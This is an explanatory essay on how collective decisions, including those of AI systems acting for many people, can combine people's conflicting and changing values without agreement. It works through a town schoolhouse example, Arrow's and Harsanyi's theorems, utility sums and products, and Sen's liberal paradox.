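# Aggregating subjective and changing human values without requiring agreement on values

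## Subjective values, changing values and three kinds of agreement

Groups often have to make a decision together even though their members disagree about what matters. Political philosophers, economists and, more recently, designers of AI systems have studied how one decision can take account of many people's values, and whether it can do so when those people will never agree on them.

Suppose a town owns an empty schoolhouse and has the money to convert it to one use. Ruth wants a chapel, because she believes the town owes God a place of worship. Daniel wants a night shelter, because people sleep outdoors in the town in winter and he thinks relieving suffering comes before anything else. Ines wants a concert hall, because for her music is a large part of what makes life worth living. A few hundred neighbours support each of them, and the building is too small to share.

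Tom, who is 24, sides with Ines for now. But he watched his parents lose interest in concerts and turn to the church in middle age, and he suspects that in ten years he may think as they do. The conversion will last thirty years, so the town is choosing both for Tom as he is now and for an older Tom, who may want something else for reasons Tom now rejects.

### Values, preferences and changes of mind

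A *value* is something a person thinks matters and would cite as a reason for a choice, unlike a momentary want. A *preference* is a ranking of one option over another. Only some preferences express a value. For example, a resident might rank the concert hall first only because it would raise the price of the house she is about to sell. Her preference is legitimate, but her neighbours would learn little from it about what she thinks a town is for.

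People who build AI systems often treat preferences as a stand-in for values. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, lists reasons for caution. Preferences can be fleeting or based on false information. People also adapt their preferences to what is available, so someone who has never lived near a concert hall may not think to ask for one. Choices also don't reliably reveal preferences. Li cites a study of two decision experiments in which about half the participants chose in ways that did not fit standard models of rational preference.

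A preference about policy depends on beliefs as well as values. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, illustrate this with the Bloomfield Track, a disputed road through rainforest in the far north of Australia. A group they call Pragmatists put the local community's needs first, believed the road served them, and wanted to keep it. Preservationists put the environment first, believed the road harmed it, and wanted to close it. Optimists also put the environment first but wanted to keep the road because they believed it would help, for example by bringing tourists who would draw wider attention to the region. A simple count of preferences would group the Optimists with the Pragmatists, even though their values were closer to those of the Preservationists.

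*Value revision* is a lasting change in what a person considers important, whatever the cause. An argument, an illness, the birth of a child or an advertising campaign can produce one. Tom revises a value if he comes to care about worship. Daniel does not if he stops supporting the shelter because the next town has just opened one, since he has only changed a belief.

It can be hard for an observer to tell a change in values from a change in beliefs. When a citizens' jury of twelve met to discuss the Bloomfield Track, none of the five options was the first choice of more than four jurors. By the end, seven wanted to close the road. Yet Dryzek and Niemeyer found no juror hostile to either environmental or community values, before or after. Jurors first saw those values as a straight trade-off and came to see them as partly compatible. That looks more like a change in beliefs than in values,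 although some jurors may also have given the environment more weight, which their final rankings alone would not show.

Tom can at least guess which way he will change, but many people cannot. In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the political philosopher Isaiah Berlin described people as "unpredictably self-transforming" and objected to political systems that fix in advance what people will need.

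### Four claims that are easy to confuse

In an argument like the one over the schoolhouse, somebody will eventually say that values are subjective. They may mean any of four things, each of which could be true even if the other three were false.

*Subjectivism* about value is the view that what is valuable depends on someone's attitudes, not on facts independent of them. On this view, if worship matters, it matters because Ruth or somebody else cares about it. Subjectivism does not imply that people value different things. Even if everyone in the town ultimately cared only about relieving suffering, subjectivism could still be true, since relieving suffering would matter because the residents cared about it. But there would be only one value and no dispute, and nobody would need to appeal to the town's culture.

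*Relativism*, in its cultural form, is the view that claims about value are true or false only relative to a culture's standards. On this view, if the town's traditions put worship first, Ines is mistaken to put music first while she lives there, however much she cares about it. A subjectivist could say that music matters because she cares about it. The two views are similar if a culture's standards are just its members' attitudes, but a relativist can also locate those standards in inherited texts and institutions that few living members care about. Such a tradition might rank worship above everything and leave no room for doubt. In that case relativism would hold but subjectivism would not, and there would be neither several basic values nor any reasonable dispute.

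*Value pluralism* is the view that there are several basic values, which can conflict and do not reduce to one. Monists, who reject this view, think there is a single ultimate value, such as happiness, and that other values are worth having only because they contribute to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) stresses that pluralism does not entail relativism and is compatible with any view about where values come from. Suppose that worship, the relief of suffering and music all matter regardless of what anyone thinks, and that every resident can see this. The residents would not disagree with each other, but each would be torn. They might also regret what they gave up even if they chose correctly. The philosophers Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams have used this kind of regret as an argument for pluralism, because if there were only one basic value, it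 is hard to see why anyone would regret getting more of it rather than less.

Berlin did more than anyone to popularise pluralism, and he carefully distinguished it from relativism. In a passage reprinted as *Berlin on Pluralism* (2007), he denied that choosing between kindness and concentration camps is like choosing whether to take milk in coffee. He thought the number of values a recognisably human being could pursue was finite: "74, or perhaps 122, or 26". He called his position "objective pluralism", though what he meant by "objective" is less clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin* offers two readings. Liberty might be an objective value because people do in fact value it and would be miserable without it, or because something in human nature makes it good for them. The first reading is close to subjectivism. *Pluralism and Coherence* instead interprets Berlin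 as a moral realist who believed that the conflicting values were real. Pluralism therefore seems compatible with both subjectivism and moral realism.

Berlin also held that values are incommensurable. He seems to have meant that they can't be measured on a common scale, and that no general rule always puts one above another. If there were such a scale, he wrote, moral decision would be something "a slide rule could, in principle, perform". This is a stronger claim than pluralism, and not all pluralists accept it. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, notes that philosophers have used the word for "a jumble of loosely related ideas". Even without a general scale, a particular case can have a clear answer. Berlin thought the first public duty was to avoid extremes of suffering, and that the concrete situation counted for almost everything. Ines could agree with him that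 music and shelter are different in kind and still conclude that the shelter should come first this winter.

The remaining claim, that *people disagree reasonably*, is that informed people who think carefully and in good faith still reach different conclusions about how to live. Larmore (1994), in *Pluralism and Reasonable Disagreement*, distinguishes this from pluralism and considers the philosopher John Rawls's use of the word "pluralism" for it misleading. *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political* starts from Rawls's claim that free reasoning leads people to a variety of reasonable religious and moral outlooks, so that a state could unite them around one only by oppression. This could be so even if exactly one outlook were true. Ruth might be right about God and Daniel wrong, even if Daniel had overlooked no argument or evidence that Ruth could show him. Larmore also quotes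 Montaigne, who thought it impossible to find two opinions exactly alike, even "in the same man at different times".

Reasonable disagreement is enough to cause the town's problem. A resident who is certain that worship is objectively the highest good still shares a schoolhouse with neighbours she cannot convince. Subjectivism would make the problem harder to resolve through discussion, since there might be no independent fact for the two sides to converge on. Whether it would also give them a reason to tolerate each other is disputed. Under pluralism, part of the conflict would be between each resident's own values, so she might have no settled ranking to bring to the meeting.

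### Agreement on values, on outcomes and on procedure

People who *agree on values* share reasons. If Ruth persuaded everyone that the town owes God a place of worship, the decision would be easy. Full agreement of this kind is rare, but people can disagree less than it appears. Dryzek and Niemeyer cite psychological research which found that, in the abstract, most people accept the same basic values and differ mainly in how they rank them. Ruth also values relieving suffering, but she ranks it below a duty to God that is not among Daniel's values.

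People who *agree on outcomes* accept the same result for different reasons. Ruth may come to support the shelter because she believes God commands her to house the poor, while Daniel supports it for secular reasons. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) argues that law depends heavily on such agreements. When people disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular and settle the case on narrow grounds. People can also agree on an abstraction but disagree about a particular issue. Sunstein's example, in a summary reproduced in the Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), is that people agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion.

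In *Democracy by Consensus*, the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu builds a theory of government on a similar distinction. He separates agreement about what is or ought to be the case from agreement about what is to be done, which he calls decisional consensus. Only decisional consensus leaves room for compromise. Ines cannot choose to believe that the schoolhouse ought to be a shelter as a favour to her neighbours, but she can agree that the town will make it one. Dryzek and Niemeyer point out that parties to a mediated dispute often agree to a result only because they fear the alternative, as when environmentalists accept "responsible development" to avoid the irresponsible kind.

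Agreement on outcomes may also break down when a new question comes up. Rawls hoped that people with different outlooks could each endorse the same basic principles of justice from within their own outlook, which he called an overlapping consensus. Dryzek and Niemeyer discuss Jeremy Waldron's example of religious toleration. A Christian may support it because each person answers to God for their own beliefs, a secular liberal because force cannot change belief, and a follower of Kant because autonomy matters so much. Waldron suspects that these reasons support different versions of toleration, which conflict in exactly the disputes the principle was meant to settle. Ruth and Daniel could likewise find that they disagree if somebody proposes evening prayers at the shelter.

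*On agreed actions without agreed notions* (2014) objects to Wiredu that some decisions may be too bound up with values for this approach to work, and adds that value differences can become dangerous if people suppress them. Dryzek and Niemeyer describe a dialogue on HIV policy in Colorado that offers some evidence on both sides. The 60 to 70 participants included gay activists and fundamentalist Christians who campaigned against gay rights. They shared an interest in preventing deaths, but remained deadlocked until, after long confrontation, each side realised that it was not going to change the other's values. Their written agreement stated that prevention methods should suit a range of moral perspectives. The activists accepted moral education in schools, and the Christians accepted sexually explicit material aimed at gay people, although each side still found the measure it accepted objectionable.

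Dryzek and Niemeyer call this agreement a *meta-consensus*, meaning that each side accepted the other's values as legitimate considerations for policy without coming to share them. This was one case, with a professional mediator and selected participants, so it shows that such an agreement is possible but is little evidence of how often to expect one.

People who *agree on procedure* accept only the way of deciding. If the town holds a vote and the concert hall loses, Ines may accept the shelter because she accepted the vote, even if she doesn't think voting is an especially good method. McClosky, in *Consensus and Ideology in American Politics*, reports the political scientist Robert Dahl's inference that political stability requires people to accept democratic procedures, but not to widely believe that those procedures are superior. People who expect to lose every time find it harder to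 keep accepting the procedure. Wiredu recalls that the dominant party in Ghana just after colonial rule had the slogan "We are many and they are few", which would have given members of the minority party little comfort.

Deciding "without consensus" here means not requiring agreement on values. It usually means going without full agreement on outcomes too, because almost any vote leaves some people who wanted something else. Agreement on procedure is much harder to give up, because without it Ines has little reason to see the result as anything more than Daniel's side getting its way. Even a procedure may require some shared values. Wiredu thinks that consensus politics and majority rule both depend on "a shared commitment to basic morality", and Dryzek and Niemeyer accept that any meta-consensus will exclude some values, such as Nazi ones. Theorists disagree about how much people must share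 before they can safely disagree about the rest.

### Two questions

Changing values affect the three kinds of agreement differently. If Tom changes his mind about what matters, any agreement on values that included him ends. An agreement on outcomes might survive if his new values also support the old result. An agreement on procedure lasts better because the town can vote again, but a second vote does little good once builders have torn out the classrooms and the money is spent.

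The first question is whether a collective decision can respect people who share no values and may revise the ones they have. It applies both to a town council and to an AI system that acts for a great many people. Voting is one answer, though formal results show limits on what any method of combining rankings can achieve. A vote taken today also leaves out what the same people will care about later.

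The second question is what happens to the answer when communities grow smaller and more alike. Ruth's, Daniel's and Ines's supporters could move to three separate towns, each with its own schoolhouse. Most of them would get the building they wanted, for reasons their neighbours shared. Tom would presumably move with Ines, and if he did come to want a chapel at 34, he would live among concertgoers.

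## Combining preferences that conflict

An *aggregation rule* is a procedure for turning many people's preferences or values into one collective ranking or choice. A show of hands is one example. AI developers also use an aggregation rule when they train a model on many people's ratings, whether or not they chose it deliberately. For the schoolhouse, majority voting is the obvious candidate.

### Majority cycles

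Suppose Ruth, Daniel and Ines form a committee to decide for the town. Ruth's second choice is the shelter. Daniel's is the concert hall, because at least everyone could use it. Ines's is the chapel, because it would have a choir.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Chapel | Shelter | Hall |
| Daniel | Shelter | Hall | Chapel |
| Ines | Hall | Chapel | Shelter |

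The committee votes on two options at a time. The chapel beats the shelter, because Ruth and Ines prefer it. The shelter beats the hall, because Ruth and Daniel prefer it. But the hall beats the chapel, because Daniel and Ines prefer it. Whatever the committee picks, two of its three members prefer the same alternative. Each member has a consistent ranking, and the inconsistency appears only when the committee combines the rankings. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

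In a cycle, whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result. If the committee starts with chapel against shelter and puts the winner against the hall, the hall wins. If it starts with shelter against hall, the chapel wins, and if it starts with hall against chapel, the shelter wins. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), the economist Kenneth Arrow thought the US Congress had recently shown this pattern in its handling of federal aid to education, where the options were no aid, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and church schools.

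Whether a cycle occurs depends on how people rank the options. If Ines moved the shelter above the chapel, the shelter would beat both other options and the committee would have a clear winner.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow wanted to know whether a cleverer rule could avoid the problem. Instead of testing rules one by one, he listed conditions that a reasonable rule should meet and asked which rules meet all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in what is now their standard form, which differs slightly from the 1950 version:

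- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works for any consistent rankings that people might have.
- *Social ordering*: the rule always returns a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Unanimity* (or weak Pareto): if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the collective ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two, and not on what anyone thinks of a third.
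- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no one person whose preferences always become the collective ones, whatever everybody else wants.

Arrow proved that if there are at least three options and two or more people, no rule meets all five conditions.

Arrow's theorem applies to values as well as personal tastes. Arrow used "tastes" for what people want for their own consumption and "values" for rankings that also reflect their general standards, such as a belief in equality. He let people rank whole states of society by any standards they considered relevant.

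It also applies to people who change their minds. Unrestricted domain lets the town adopt a rule before it knows what residents value or will come to value. Independence links the town's rankings before and after those values change. If Tom lost interest in concert halls but still ranked the chapel and the shelter as before, the town's ranking of those two would have to stay the same. The economist Ian Little objected to this in 1952. He accepted that new tastes may call for "a new world and a new order", but saw no reason why the new order should correspond to the old one in any particular way.

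### Why the conditions clash

Arrow proved his result for a group of two, which is enough to show why the problem arises. Suppose only Ruth and Daniel are on the committee, and neither ranks any two options equally.

Suppose the rule lets Ruth win when she prefers the chapel to the shelter and Daniel disagrees. Suppose also that Ruth ranks the options chapel, shelter, hall, and Daniel ranks them shelter, hall, chapel. The rule puts the chapel above the shelter because Ruth wins that dispute, and the shelter above the hall because both prefer it. To avoid a cycle, it must also put the chapel above the hall. But Daniel prefers the hall to the chapel, so Ruth has won a dispute over another pair.

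By independence, Ruth must win that dispute every time, whatever she and Daniel think about the shelter. Arrow repeated this step until Ruth won on every pair, which would make her a dictator. So the rule cannot let her win even one disputed pair, and the same is true for Daniel.

The only other possibility is to treat every dispute as a tie. Suppose Ruth still ranks the options chapel, shelter, hall, while Daniel now ranks them hall, chapel, shelter. Both prefer the chapel to the shelter, so the chapel ranks higher. They disagree about the shelter and the hall, so those two tie. The chapel must therefore rank above the hall. But Ruth and Daniel also disagree about the chapel and the hall, so those two should tie, which is a contradiction and eliminates the last remaining rule.

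Adding Ines gives more possible rules, but none of them works. *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow* (D'Antoni, 2024) shows that only eight candidate rules remain for three voters without ties. Unless all three agree about a pair, one voter disagrees with the other two, so a rule only has to settle, for each voter, whether that voter's preference wins when the other two oppose it.

- If nobody can win alone, the rule is majority voting, which produces the cycle in the table.
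- If everybody can win alone, the minority always wins, and the same rankings produce the cycle in reverse.
- If only Ruth can win alone, she wins every dispute, since she is otherwise in the winning pair. She is a dictator. There is one such rule for each person.
- If everyone except Daniel can win alone, Daniel loses every dispute. There is again one such rule for each person.

The last kind of rule also leads to a cycle. Suppose Ruth changes her mind in favor of the shelter and now ranks the options shelter, chapel, hall. Daniel ranks them shelter, hall, chapel, and Ines ranks them hall, shelter, chapel. The rule places the shelter above the chapel because all three people prefer it. It then places the chapel above the hall because Ruth alone prefers that order, and the hall above the shelter because Ines alone does.

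The dictator is harder to find in a town of thousands. Geanakoplos (2005), in *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, imagines that every resident ranks the chapel last, and that they then move it to first place one resident at a time. By unanimity, the chapel is last in the town's ranking at the start and first at the end. Geanakoplos shows that the town can never rank it in between, so a single resident's change must move it from last to first. He then shows that this resident is a dictator.

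### What each way out gives up

Towns do make decisions, and each practical method they use drops at least one of Arrow's assumptions. Some people, following the political scientist William Riker, have nonetheless concluded that government by the will of the people is an illusion.

| Method | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Majority voting, only where preferences fall along a single line | Unrestricted domain |
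| Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |
| A veto for each member of a fixed group | Part of social ordering, since ties no longer have to be consistent |
| Median grading, which ranks options by their middle grade | The assumption that people submit only rankings |
| Adding up utilities | The same assumption, and the ban on comparing one person's gains with another's |

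Majority voting works well on some questions. Suppose the town is deciding how much to spend on the schoolhouse roof. Each resident has a favourite amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that, with an odd number of such voters, majority voting never cycles, and the middle voter's favourite amount wins.

The three uses of the schoolhouse do not line up like this. If they did, nobody would rank the middle one last, but each use is somebody's last choice. Discussion might help, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that deliberation sometimes brings preferences closer to this pattern. Arrow thought the solution was to restrict the range of preferences, and concluded that people's ethical norms must be "sufficiently similar". That would again require some shared values, although people can agree on how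 the options line up without agreeing on which is best.

The Borda count allows any rankings but gives people a reason to misreport them. Suppose each person ranks four options, giving four points to their first choice and so on down to one point for their last. Ines ranks them hall, shelter, chapel, library, and two neighbours rank them shelter, hall, chapel, library. The shelter wins by 11 points to the hall's 10. If Ines pretends that the shelter is her last choice, it drops to 9 points and the hall wins. The result changes even though nobody has changed their mind about whether the hall is better than the shelter. Jean-Charles de Borda is said to have replied that he intended the method for honest people.

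Weakening the demand for a consistent ranking offers limited help. For example, the chapel could tie with the shelter, and the shelter with the hall, while the chapel still beats the hall. Allan Gibbard showed that, if Arrow's other conditions hold, there must then be a group whose members each have a veto. The collective prefers one option to another whenever every member of this group does, and never when any member prefers the reverse.

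Grades contain more information than rankings. If Daniel grades the shelter "excellent", he ranks it above the hall whether he grades the hall "good" or "terrible". With an odd number of voters, ranking options by their median grade satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, as theorists have adapted them to grades. However, people need to mean similar things by the grades. If Ruth calls a building "good" when Ines would call it "excellent", the grades may contain little more information than the rankings, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies.

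### Comparing one person's gain with another's loss

Rankings leave out how much people care. Most residents might slightly prefer the hall, while a few people who sleep outdoors badly need the shelter. An *interpersonal comparison* is a judgment that one person gains more from an option than another loses. Blackorby and Bossert consider richer information of this kind the most promising escape from Arrow's theorem. Arrow rejected this approach because he thought there was "no meaningful interpersonal comparison of utilities".

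A person's choices between lotteries can show how strongly they prefer something relative to their other preferences. Suppose Ruth can choose either the shelter for certain or a lottery that gives the chapel with some probability and the hall otherwise. If she is indifferent when the chance of a chapel is 40 per cent, then on a scale where the hall is 0 and the chapel is 1, the shelter is 0.4. These numbers are her *utilities*, though the scale could also run from 0 to 100. The same method gives utilities for Daniel, but neither person's choices show how many of Ruth's points equal one of his. The economist Amartya Sen proved that measuring strength of preference within each person does not avoid Arrow's problem unless one can also compare utilities between people.

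Subjectivism makes this harder because it removes a possible common standard. Suppose that sleeping in the warm matters more than having a place to worship, regardless of anyone's attitudes. Then a person sleeping outdoors gains more from the shelter than Ruth loses, however strongly she feels. An objectivist can look for such facts, though they may be hard to know. If subjectivism is true, the comparison has to rest on people's attitudes alone.

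Subjectivists can still compare how much people care, since attitudes are facts about people's minds, but they have to decide what to measure. Ruth might calmly sell her house to pay for the chapel, while Ines might weep over the concert hall but give up very little for it. Whether Ruth cares more depends on whether sacrifice or intensity of feeling is the better measure. That choice looks like a value judgment, and Ruth and Ines may well disagree about it.

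The economist Lionel Robbins argued that comparing different people's utility involves ethical judgments. According to *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, this made unanimity the test for welfare economics, so economists could not say whether a change increased social utility if it left even one person worse off. *10 remarks on the foundations of welfare economics* (2021) suggests that scepticism about such comparisons, and about morality in general, motivated the whole theory of social choice. But unanimity gives little guidance in a dispute where somebody has to lose. As Arrow pointed out, limiting society to changes that injure no one gives existing conditions a special moral status.

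### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi was more willing to compare people. In 1955 he proved a theorem that seems to lead from modest assumptions to adding up utilities. It assumes that:

- each person values a lottery at the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities;
- the collective ranking treats lotteries in the same way;
- if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the collective ranking is too.

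Harsanyi proved that the collective utility of an option must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities. If the individual utilities are *u*₁, *u*₂, … and their weights are *w*₁, *w*₂, …, the collective utility is *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + …, plus a constant that does not affect the ranking.

By the last assumption, collective utility depends only on individual utilities. If a coin toss decides between the chapel and the shelter, each person's utility for the toss is halfway between their utilities for the two buildings. Collective utility for the toss must also be halfway between its values for the two buildings. The only formula that works this way for every lottery is a weighted sum plus a constant.

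Harsanyi's theorem gives a reason to add people's utilities, but it does not determine the weights. It does not even guarantee that they are positive, which requires a stronger assumption about unanimity. If someone triples all of Daniel's utilities and divides his weight by three, the collective ranking stays the same. "Equal weights" therefore means nothing until somebody decides how Daniel's units compare with Ruth's, and the theorem does not provide that comparison.

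Critics have also questioned whether a collective should treat lotteries as an individual does. Suppose the town considers the chapel and the shelter equally good. Harsanyi's assumptions then require it to be indifferent between choosing the chapel and tossing a coin to decide between the two. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a lottery can be fairer, because it gives everyone a chance of getting what they prefer.

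The theorem also assumes that everyone accepts the same probabilities. In the Bloomfield Track dispute, people disagreed about both the road's effects and what mattered. Later theorists showed that when people differ in their beliefs as well as their values, assumptions like Harsanyi's generally cannot all hold.

### Adding or multiplying utilities

Adding is not the only way to combine utilities. The *utilitarian sum* adds everyone's utilities and picks the option with the highest total. The *Nash product*, named after the mathematician John Nash and his theory of bargaining, multiplies them instead. The two rules can disagree even with two people and two options:

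| | First person | Second person | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option X | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| Option Y | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 |

X has the higher sum and Y has the higher product. Suppose the second person's preferences stay the same, but someone measures them in units a third of the size, which triples the numbers. X becomes (10, 3) and Y becomes (5, 15). The sums are now 13 and 20, so Y now has the higher sum. The products are 30 and 75, so Y still has the higher product. Tripling one person's numbers triples every product, so it cannot change their order. Ranking options by their product therefore does not require anyone to decide how one person's units compare with another's.

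However, multiplying utilities does need an agreed zero point. Adding 20 to the second person's original utility for both options gives (10, 21) for X and (5, 25) for Y. X still has the higher sum, 31 to 30, but it now also has the higher product, 210 to 125. Before the change, Y had the higher product.

In bargaining theory, zero is the utility each person gets if they fail to agree. For the schoolhouse, that might mean leaving it empty. Suppose Ruth thinks that anything except a chapel would be worse than an empty building. Her utilities for the shelter and the hall would then be negative, and multiplying negative numbers can give terrible options high scores. Bargaining theory avoids this by considering only options that leave nobody below zero, which would give Ruth a veto over both the shelter and the hall. Residents who disagree about the schoolhouse may also disagree about what should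 count as zero.

The product tends to favour people who have little. Raising someone from 1 to 2 doubles the product, and so does raising someone else from 5 to 10. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether people find multiplying more reasonable than adding. They asked adults in the United States to imagine that a local health department wanted feedback on three proposals affecting three groups of equal size. Depending on the version, the proposals cut waiting times, travel times or the cost of a medical visit, or added years of life. Participants chose the "best compromise".

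In one example, the proposals reduced the cost of a visit by these amounts:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal 1 | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Proposal 2 | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Proposal 3 | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The sum favours Proposal 2 and the product favours Proposal 3. The main experiment used 18 scenarios in which the rules disagreed, each with four kinds of benefit. It collected 216 responses in each of four conditions. Participants saw the numbers alone, or the numbers with a chart whose areas represented the sum, a chart whose volumes represented the product, or both charts.

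Participants who saw charts chose the option favoured by the product in 145 to 165 of 216 responses, depending on which charts they saw, and the option favoured by the sum in only 24 to 38. The product was chosen most often by people who saw only the chart designed to represent the sum, so the charts probably did not create the preference. Without charts, 116 responses matched the product and 37 matched the sum. Participants without charts seem to have found the task harder. When both rules favoured the same proposal, they chose it in only 56 of 132 responses, compared with 85 to 100 for those with charts.

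This is good evidence that many people dislike raising the total by leaving one group with almost nothing, but weaker evidence about conflicts between values. The researchers gave participants numbers in a common unit, measured all gains from zero and kept every outcome at one or above. Those choices settled in advance the questions that would divide Ruth and Daniel. The phrase "best compromise" may also have encouraged people to choose an even split.

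The choice of rule matters more in some cases than in others. When Moore and colleagues generated outcomes at random between 1 and 101, the rules gave different results about 17 per cent of the time. In data from Moral Machine, a large survey about moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, they gave different results in only 89 of 12,600 cases.

### A private sphere for each person

All these methods combine everyone's preferences about everything, but many people would say that some matters are nobody else's business. Amartya Sen's *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) gives the example of someone who wants pink walls at home, which society should allow even if a majority would prefer white. Sen proved that even a very small private sphere can conflict with unanimity.

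His best-known example involves two people, whom Econlib calls Mr Prude and Mr Lewd, and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Prude would most like nobody to read the book, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it.

Suppose each man has the final say over his own reading. Prude would rather nobody read the book than read it himself, so "nobody" ranks above "Prude". Lewd would rather read it himself than have nobody read it, so "Lewd" ranks above "nobody". But both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so by unanimity "Prude" ranks above "Lewd". The rankings form a cycle from "nobody" to "Prude" to "Lewd" and back to "nobody".

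The clash requires only unrestricted domain, unanimity, and two people who each have the final say over at least one pair of options. It does not depend on Arrow's independence condition, which critics have often blamed for his theorem.

In one reply to Sen, Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) argue that his account of rights often conflicts with our intuitive view of them. They describe rights using a *game form*, which specifies what each person may do and what happens as a result. On this view, Prude has the right to read the book or leave it alone, but this right does not determine how society should rank the outcomes. This seems closer to how people ordinarily think of rights, but it does not remove the conflict. If both men do as they like, Prude leaves the book alone and Lewd reads it, although both would have preferred the reverse.

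Prude and Lewd could agree that Prude will read the book and Lewd will not. People often agree not to use a right in exchange for something, and a liberal need not object. But the deal would be awkward to enforce, because someone would have to check that Prude was really reading and that Lewd was not. Both men would also be tempted to break it.

Another reply is to ignore preferences about other people's private lives. If Prude's and Lewd's views about each other's reading don't count, the conflict disappears. But somebody has to decide which preferences to ignore. Arrow had already noted that a man's dislike of factory smoke on his land can't be formally distinguished from his distaste for "heathenism in Central Africa". Most people would count only the dislike of smoke, but Arrow thought this was itself a value judgment. Ruth might likewise call it a value judgment when a neighbour thinks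 her prayers are none of the town's business.

Another option is to give up unanimity, at least in cases like this. Prude and Lewd agree on an outcome, Prude because he wants to protect Lewd from the book and Lewd because he likes the idea of Prude having to read it. It is not obvious that society should act on their agreement when each man's reason is about what the other should read. Sen (1996), in *Rights*, suggests that the paradox can change how we interpret preference and unanimity, and that it raises questions about how people form preferences when their lives are interdependent.

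Mapping Ignorance reports that the philosopher Hun Chung has proved that rights can still conflict with unanimity when each person describes and understands the options in their own way. For example, Prude might see corruption where Lewd sees literature. Some philosophers had hoped that allowing for such differences in the theory would ease the problem.

The paradox may be less of a problem in practice. *Constitutional and Liberal Rights* (1996) considers rights set by a constitution that every member of a community has agreed to. These rights can lead to a similar paradox, but if the drafters chose the right actions to protect, conflicts should be rare and the losses small. The town would still need to agree on which actions to protect. For example, Daniel may think Ruth should decide whether she works on Sundays, while Ruth may think the town owes God a day of rest as well as a chapel.

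## Whether a decision procedure can avoid imposing values

Nobody on the committee can prove the others wrong about the schoolhouse. A resident who is tired of the argument may conclude that the town should stop taking sides, and might reason like this:

1. Values are subjective.
2. So nobody's values have authority over anyone else's.
3. So a collective decision must favour nobody's values.

If this argument worked, town councils and AI developers could use a view about the nature of value to decide how to treat people who disagree. The argument assumes subjectivism, which is controversial, but it has problems even if subjectivism is true.

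### From subjectivism to neutrality

The step from 1 to 2 depends on what "authority" means. Ruth's values might have authority because they are correct, or Ruth might have authority because she has the right to decide. Subjectivism rules out only the idea that her values are correct regardless of anyone's attitudes, and the right to decide can have another source. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2006), in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, points out that a parent on a bus has the right to decide whether to discipline her child, even if another passenger would decide better. Similarly, a mayor might have the right to choose a use for the schoolhouse because the residents elected her.

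People who reject subjectivism can also accept 2. Ruth might be certain that God wants a chapel and still think that her certainty gives her no right to overrule Daniel.

The word "must" creates a different problem in the step from 2 to 3. If subjectivism is true, a duty to favour nobody also depends on someone's attitudes. Ines may care about neutrality, but a neighbour who doesn't care about it has not overlooked any fact.

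Williams (1972), in *Interlude*, argued that a popular form of relativism about societies is inconsistent. Its supporters hold that "right" can only mean "right for a given society", and that it is therefore wrong for one society to condemn or interfere with the values of another. But they mean that interference is wrong for everybody, which their own definition rules out. The most they can consistently say is that non-interference is right for their own society, a weaker claim that may be false. Williams traced the confusion to an attempt to derive a universal rule of tolerance from the fact that societies differ. Moral disagreements between societies can include disagreement about how to treat people with other moral outlooks.

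He did not think that this justified interference, and he acknowledged that many people have wrongly interfered in other societies, often with great brutality. His point was that the nature of morality doesn't settle whether interference is justified. If a burglar finds the homeowner trying to murder somebody, it is at least not obvious that the burglar must stand back because he is trespassing.

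The objection applies equally to individuals. A careful subjectivist can avoid the contradiction by saying, "I care about neutrality, and I think most of you do too." But this makes neutrality one more value in the town, and Ruth may rank it below her duty to God. Ressler (2008), in *Relativism and Tolerance Revisited*, argues that neither relativism nor tolerance requires the other.

A moral premise could support neutrality between people's values, which subjectivism cannot. For example, if everybody deserves equal respect, perhaps the town shows Daniel too little of it by putting Ruth's values first. Waldron has defended majority voting in roughly this way, saying that equal votes are a form of respect for persons. Eisgruber (2002), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, quotes him on this but rejects the idea that disagreement alone obliges a democratic government to be neutral. Respecting people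 is also different from being neutral between their values, since the town could respect Daniel by listening to him and counting his vote, and still build a chapel.

### Three ways to favour nobody

It also isn't clear what it would mean to favour nobody. If it means choosing an outcome that suits everybody's values equally, the town can't do that with one building. Even leaving the schoolhouse empty would favour the residents who care most about low taxes.

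Favouring nobody could instead mean justifying decisions with reasons that don't rank one way of life above another. The council might build the concert hall because most residents asked for it, without declaring that music matters more than worship. Ruth still loses the chapel, but the council hasn't told her that her religion is worth less.

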